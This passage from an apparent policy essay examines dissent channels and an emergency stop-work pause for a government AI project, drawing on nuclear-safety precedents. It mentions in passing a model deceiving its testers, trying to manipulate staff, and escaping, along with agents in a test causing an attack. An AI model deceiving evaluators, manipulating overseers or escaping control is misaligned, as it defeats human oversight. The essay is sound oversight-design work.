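Workers who have a cord won't necessarily pull it. In a widely quoted press comparison from the 2000s, workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled theirs about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford plant in Michigan pulled a similar one about twice a week. These figures are rough, and the plants differed in other ways. But Toyota's workers could see every day that managers expected them to use the cord and that most stops were short. Stops would be harder to keep short in an AI program, because it usually takes more than a minute to establish whether a model is deceiving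 its testers.

### The Hastings-Woodhouse proposal

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 report is the most detailed public plan for dissent inside a centralized government AI project, though it takes no position on whether the government should have such a project. Her dissent channel resembles the NRC's and would also be open to employees and contractors. A panel would have to reach a conclusion on each dispute, whereas the State Department only has to acknowledge a disagreement and reply. Members of an internal audit team could sit on the panel, surrogates could represent people who feared retaliation, and anyone dissatisfied with the result could appeal.

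For imminent dangers, the plan adds an emergency pause:

1. A member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk tells a designated contact, who halts the training run. No other approval is necessary.
2. Within an hour or so, the staff member explains the reasons in writing to the teams responsible for compliance and risk monitoring.
3. If the threat seems credible, the case goes within a few more hours to an oversight board and a senior official in the executive branch.
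4. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it. If nobody resolves the matter lower down, the board decides whether to resume.
5. Before training resumes, the technical team presents a safety case to the board. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would not interact with the model during their turn, in case it tried to manipulate them. The president could also order a halt through the contact, because the data centers would have no outside connection.

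The board would also have to approve a safety case at other points, including before training, before staff used a new model internally and before anyone gave it more access. Important decisions would need a supermajority. The people who wanted to proceed would have to persuade a separate body, unlike at Rocky Flats, where the Atomic Energy Commission judged its own safety.

Hastings-Woodhouse expects that developers may be able to train very advanced models before they can make convincing safety cases for them, and concludes that long pauses are likely. But if every emergency stop required a full safety case, one mistaken stop by a junior researcher could halt the project indefinitely. A workable version of the plan would let reviewers clear an obvious false alarm quickly and require a full safety case only for stops that reveal a real problem.

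The emergency pause also applies mainly to training. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the danger came from agents running in a test, so pausing a training run would not have stopped them. Stop-work authority would have to cover tests and internal use too, and staff would need a reliable way to shut down every running copy of a model and cancel its passwords.

Most other recent proposals cover only part of this ground:

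| Proposal or law | What it would add | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection from reprisal | Any duty to settle the technical dispute |
| California's SB 53 | An anonymous channel with monthly updates | Independent review panels and a power to stop work |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors | Independent tests by people with secure facilities | A route for staff who disagree |
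| Bills for a federal AI regulator | An outside body that could block a dangerous model | An emergency stop for staff |

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, wants the NRC to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources." An AI program could similarly assign one reviewer to a minor dispute and a full panel to a serious one. But a manager who had misjudged a hazard would probably also consider an objection about it minor, so someone else should decide how much review the objection gets.

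### What false alarms would cost

Managers might reasonably worry that hundreds of people with a stop button would never let a training run finish. Suppose that 500 staff can each stop a run, and each has a 0.2 percent chance per month of doing so by mistake. On average there will be one mistaken stop a month. The cost depends on how long it lasts:

| Length of each mistaken stop | Share of a 30-day month lost | Time lost per year |
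|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14% | 12 hours |
| 1 hour in nine cases out of ten, 72 hours in the tenth | 1.1% | 4 days |
| 72 hours | 10% | 36 days |

Losing an hour a month is trivial. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, faults and maintenance interrupted the run 466 times in 54 days, and the computers still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. If mistaken stops were ten times as common as in the example, one-hour stops would take up only 1.4 percent of the month, but 72-hour stops, one after another, would take up all of it. Having reviewers on duty around the clock to keep stops short therefore matters more than limiting who can stop a run.

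The 0.2 percent is only an assumption, and too few stops may be the greater danger. If 500 AI researchers filed formal objections as rarely as NRC staff file DPOs, they would file about one every two years. Stopping a run for an hour should be easier than filing a DPO, but staff might still hesitate to interrupt hundreds of colleagues. A manager could reduce that hesitation by holding regular drills and thanking people whose alarms turn out to be false.

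After twenty false alarms, reviewers may assume that the next one is false too, as the Navy's headquarters came to treat expired certifications as routine. The table leaves out this risk, which the program could reduce by recording the reason for every stop and having someone outside the project check a sample of the decisions to resume.

### Sabotage and pressure from rivals

A spy or a disgruntled employee could use the pause to slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk and relies on senior staff having to approve any pause longer than an hour. A saboteur who caused a one-hour stop every day would reduce the project's running time by about 4 percent and would soon attract attention.

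Her more cautious alternative is to let staff request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would review quickly. This would prevent most sabotage but might be too slow if a model was already escaping. A program could also allow each person one immediate stop a month and require a colleague's agreement for any further stops. The security office shouldn't treat a stop by itself as evidence of disloyalty, or the program could repeat what happened to Ed Bricker at Hanford.

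The single contact is a weak point because a director could pressure that person or be standing next to them when the call came. It would be safer to have two contacts in different chains of command, either of whom could halt the run.

A short pause would hardly affect a race with China, but a pause of several months could use up the whole lead. The board would then feel pressure to accept a weak safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single national project could at least set one standard without the risk of a less careful American company overtaking it. That advantage disappears if officials think a foreign rival is close. She therefore wants the project to prepare for diplomacy and develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that leaders have an alternative to resuming the race.

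### A board that lacks expertise or members

The plan depends on board members who can tell a strong safety case from a weak one. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from research groups such as METR. But the project may already have hired many of the best candidates, and others may be foreign citizens who can't get a clearance. The remaining candidates might depend on the project's staff to explain the evidence, which would recreate the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

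Her main model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, although hers would have binding powers. When she published the proposal in September 2025, the Safety Board lacked a quorum and could no longer issue formal recommendations. If an AI board had to approve work before it could continue, the lack of a quorum would block the next training run, so a president who wanted the project to advance would have a reason to appoint members. But that president could appoint people who would approve anything. Requiring expertise by law, as Congress did for the Safety Board, would help only if the Senate enforced it.

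An executive might also ignore the board or remove its members. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. The Navy's submarine program partly addresses this problem, because a manager can't use a submarine without a safety certificate. In an AI project, people could start a training run without a certificate unless the system itself required separate approvals from, say, the project's director and the board. Such a technical lock would not stop a determined president, but it would prevent a director from quietly skipping the board.

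### What needs an act of Congress

A program head could set up much of this in a memo and cancel it in another:

| Safeguard | Who could create it | Who could weaken or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent panels, surrogates and deadlines | The program head | The program head or a successor |
| The one-contact pause | The program head | The program head or a successor |
| The same rules for several agencies | The president, by executive order | The president or a successor |
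| A board with legally binding authority | Congress | Congress, or a president who leaves seats empty |
| New legal protection for people who use the channel | Congress | Congress, or officials who don't enforce it |
| A duty to send dissents to congressional committees | Congress | Congress, or officials who delay or censor them |

The lack of legal protection for people who use dissent channels is a serious gap. The Office of Special Counsel told POGO that it was "untested" whether using such a channel is enough by itself to qualify someone for whistleblower protection. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to explicitly protect employees and contractors who use these channels. She also wants the law to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, even if they can't show a "substantial and specific danger." If the project belonged to an intelligence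 agency, Congress would also have to amend the separate intelligence whistleblower laws.

Congress can also keep checking whether a dissent process works. After the NRC's study of reprisal, lawmakers required the agency to report on its response, and it did. A similar law for an AI program could require an annual count of dissents, stops, reversals and reprisal complaints, with a classified annex for details.

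A program head who wanted staff to listen to and trust them could adopt dissent and stop-work rules without waiting for Congress. But the head could also suspend those rules when someone used them to delay an important model. Congress could make that harder by forbidding the program to spend money on any major training run that the board had not approved. An official who went ahead anyway would then risk breaking federal spending law as well as the program's own rules.
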